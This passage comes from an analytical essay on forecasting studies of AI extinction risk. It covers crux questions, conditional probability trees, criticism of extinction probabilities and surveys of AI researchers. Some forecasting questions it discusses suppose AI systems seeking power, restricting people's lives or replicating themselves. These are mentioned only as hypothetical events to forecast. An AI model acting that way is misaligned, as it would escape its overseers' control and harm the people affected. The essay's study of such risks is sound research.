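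Popular questions are an easy standard to beat. Two of them, one about language models playing chess and one about AI making films, scored zero. People choose questions on forecasting websites because the subject interests them, and the websites don't select questions for how much we would learn about extinction from the answers.

The method's true advantage is probably less than ninefold, because FRI picked most of the interview questions for doing well in the first round but picked the popular questions by their number of users. It also picked two interview questions at random from those that had done badly, and these scored 0.02% and 0.26%, less than the two best popular questions.

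One forecaster also accounts for most of the score of the top question for 2030, on AI systems restricting people's lives. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster and about 0.5% on average for the other seven. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would be roughly sixfold. The order of the questions is uncertain, because FRI found no statistically significant difference between any two of them.

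### What would several answers do together?

The 2023 collaboration couldn't show how much a combination of events would change anyone's mind. For the trees study, FRI took four of the superforecasters' best questions and asked for a forecast under each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and seven superforecasters replied.

A simplified version of their tree uses two of the questions and starts from a 0.94% risk of extinction. The first is whether experts will conclude by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical to make. The second is whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, in which case the risk would rise to 6.21%. If neither happened, it would fall by about half. The branch where both happen accounts for nearly a fifth of the risk these forecasters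 saw (2.82% × 6.21% = 0.18%, out of 0.94%).

The full tree adds the questions about AI restricting people's lives and about developers disabling a power-seeking AI. If all four events happened, these skeptics' average risk estimate would rise 10.7-fold, to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. Combined evidence could therefore change their estimates substantially, but even the higher average would be below the 16.8% at which the concerned experts started.

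The size of these changes depends on the averaging method. In the separate survey, the question about a million deaths raised the superforecasters' forecasts 23-fold on average, more than all four events do in the tree. That figure averages each person's own multiple, so a single person with a low forecast and a strong reaction could dominate it. For the tree, FRI averaged the probabilities first, which gives more influence to people with high forecasts, so neither figure describes a typical skeptic very well.

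All of these superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 collaboration as skeptics, so the tree also provides a small follow-up to it. In July 2023 their average forecast for extinction was 0.25%. When they filled in the tree in early 2024, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while five had made no change. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed the two forecasters' minds. Together these changes add half a percentage point to the average. The rest of the rise to 0.94% probably comes mostly from FRI averaging the chance of each scenario separately from the risk within it.

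### Do the two studies agree?

The broad pattern is the same in both studies. The superforecasters would learn most from concrete harms and lethal technology, and the experts would learn more from news about alignment. In the 2023 study, the question about a technology able to cause extinction ranked second among the skeptics and was worth nothing to the median concerned participant. In the trees study, the similar question about pathogens was worth more than seven times as much to the superforecasters as to the experts.

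This is weak confirmation, because the superforecasters were the same people and FRI drew the experts from its list of candidates for the 2023 concerned group. It mostly shows that these forecasters gave similar answers to similar questions. The interviews are somewhat better evidence. Of the 21 experts, 15 named a sign related to alignment and 10 named a concrete harm, while all three superforecasters named a concrete harm. But FRI found these experts, too, through its funder and its own contacts.

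The trees study also differs from the 2023 findings. Both groups gave their highest average score for 2030 to the same question, about AI restricting people's lives. But one strong opinion raised the average in each group, so this may not be a crux for most people.

The experts also found later questions far more informative. Those resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving in 2030 (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages were nearly equal, at 1.5% and 1.2%. Nearly all the questions in the 2023 collaboration resolved by 2030, which may be part of the reason FRI found only weak cruxes for the concerned group. The one long-range question, on world economic growth up to 2070, scored higher with that group than any other question. However, a crux that resolves in 2070 is of little use for deciding what to do about AI now.

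FRI posted several of the best questions from the trees study on two public forecasting platforms to see whether people would answer them. It suspected that complex, technical questions would be less fun. It also talked with Metaculus about using value of information to find the most useful questions. FRI does not seem to have published how much interest its questions attracted, and the earliest won't resolve until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers could then ask the original forecasters for new estimates and check whether they change their minds as they had predicted.

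### Can people share a list of questions?

In both studies, everyone judged questions from a common list. If Molly is right that people divide a problem in different ways, one person's key question may not fit how another person thinks about it. In the trees study, experts supplied most of the questions and superforecasters judged them. The superforecasters may have given alignment low scores because they think it matters little, or because they think about the risk in other terms, such as how hard it is to kill everyone.

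FRI chose five people to predict the experts' choices because they had worked closely with the concerned experts. Their predictions illustrate how hard it is to think in someone else's terms. For the 2030 questions, their ranking was close to the reverse of the experts'. They put a question about AI buying goods and services without human help in the bottom half, but it came second among the experts. Only four or five experts rated each of these questions, so chance may explain some of the mismatch.

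A shared list of questions can still show how much each person expects to learn from a given event, but not why. FRI's interviews produced individual trees that people could have exchanged, as Molly recommends, but FRI pooled the questions for the later surveys.

### Is there any basis for a probability of extinction?

A more fundamental criticism is that nobody can estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction well enough for the number to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these estimates mislead governments by making guesses look like measurements. They republished the essay in autumn 2026, when such probabilities had become prominent in public debate. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI on its panel of AI experts.

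Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability, starting with past cases. Car insurers look at accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, but only for current technology.

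Another way is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

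That leaves personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who predicts elections well has not shown skill at predicting alien landings. They also argue that a record is very weak evidence of how well someone judges rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%. By their estimate, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

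Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the log score. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, though it would take a lot of work. It would be harder to show that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting AI extinction.

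Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most risk estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high number can signal commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. They accept that some biases might work in the other direction, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty about the risk applies to their own argument too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident, without separate evidence, that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" it.

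### The case for stating numbers anyway

A product manager at Metaculus responded in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can see who predicts AI progress accurately. The product manager presents probabilities as one tool alongside others, such as scenario planning. Accountability is a good reason to forecast the events on FRI's lists for 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones. But if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and a century without extinction would barely distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%.

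Numbers can also expose disagreement, even when they are inaccurate. Many of FRI's skeptics called AI a serious threat, as did the concerned group, so without their forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, the two groups might have seemed to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in which a label alone would have hidden how worried someone was, although they use it to show how differently people interpret the same number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, a figure that bewildered experts.

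Forecasts of milestones have problems too, because a milestone can be defined much more narrowly than its name suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave it a 96% chance. But the answer depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that exam results even show whether AI can replace workers.

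FRI happened to use the same question in the trees study. In 2023, the superforecasters gave it a 53% chance on average and the experts 60%. Learning the answer was worth 0.14% of the maximum to the superforecasters and 4.19% to the experts.

### Do comparisons survive if the numbers are wrong?

FRI's findings about cruxes can hold even if everyone's forecast of catastrophe is wrong, because a question's value to a person depends on what that person believes, correctly or not. But a ranking of questions would be useless if small errors in the forecasts could easily reverse it.

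To see when this happens, suppose a forecaster considers two events. Event A is 5% likely and would multiply the risk by five. Event B is 20% likely and would double it. The table gives each question's percent of maximum, first as stated and then with two mistakes corrected.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk of 0.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Overall risk should have been 0.01% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
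| Event A should only have tripled the risk | 0.9% | 1.3% |

A tenfold error in the overall risk lowers both scores but leaves A well ahead, as long as the forecaster is right about how much each event would multiply the risk. A much smaller error about the effect of A reverses the order. Rankings are therefore fairly robust to the errors that critics of extinction probabilities emphasize most, but sensitive to mistakes in individual conditional forecasts. FRI's participants changed their conditional forecasts substantially when they had more time.

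The result for Blake and Yael, the typical pair on the replication question, is similarly stable. By FRI's formula, a question about self-replicating AI would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Dividing all of Blake's risk estimates by ten lowers this to about 5.1%, and halving all of Yael's raises it to about 5.6%. So the finding that one good question would settle little doesn't depend on how accurate either person's overall level of risk is.

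A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how much the restriction would reduce the risk, which depends on absolute probabilities and on cause and effect. Will Aldred raised a related problem in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the trees study. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. This surprised Aldred, because a frightening event might also make leaders take the danger seriously and so lower the risk. As in the 2023 collaboration, the answers combine what an event would reveal about the risk with how it would change the risk.

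### Two camps or a range of opinion?

A survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, suggests that views on AI risk form a more continuous range than the two opposing groups compared in the 2023 collaboration. AI Impacts collected the results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent a survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

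AI Impacts worded this question in three ways. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the lowest quarter gave 1% or less. The answers therefore fall into four roughly equal groups: 1% or less, between 1% and 10%, from 10% to just under 25%, and 25% or more.

FRI looked for skeptics with estimates below 1% and concerned participants with estimates above 10%, so it did not try to recruit people in between, where nearly a quarter of AI researchers may fall. Hanania concludes that AI researchers "can't agree on anything." That seems fair, since the middle half of their answers covers a 25-fold range. These figures can't rule out some clustering, especially around round numbers, but they don't show the gap between low and high estimates that two separate camps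 would produce. Field's survey found two clusters of opinion about whether AI is a controllable tool, but people in the same cluster can give very different probabilities.

The AI Impacts figures are not directly comparable with FRI's. Humanity could permanently lose power without anyone dying, so that outcome would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition. Some of the researchers who answered 10% might give a much lower figure for extinction alone.

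Wording also affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how that survey framed the subject. Wording can matter even more on other topics. According to Portfolio, researchers in 2024 gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of every occupation being automatable only by 2098.

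The median for extinction or severe loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This may exaggerate the change in opinion. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and only 51% gave 10% or more in 2024, so a modest shift could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

The people who replied may also differ from the 90% who didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this problem with AI Impacts' surveys and advise policymakers to ignore averages from polls of researchers. Grace argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the project's methods are. The 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

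Interviews with employees of those companies have the opposite weakness. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers a 2026 series of interviews by Palisade Research with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda, one of the five alignment researchers in FRI's question, put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are overrepresented. FRI recruited many of its concerned participants in a similar way.

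People can also support the same policy with very different probabilities in mind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

At least a quarter of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1% or less, so superforecasters are not the only people who give low estimates. FRI could find the participants its studies lacked among these researchers. If they named the same cruxes as FRI's skeptics, the likely explanation would be their shared view of the risk. If they named alignment instead, the skeptics' choices would probably have more to do with how superforecasters think.
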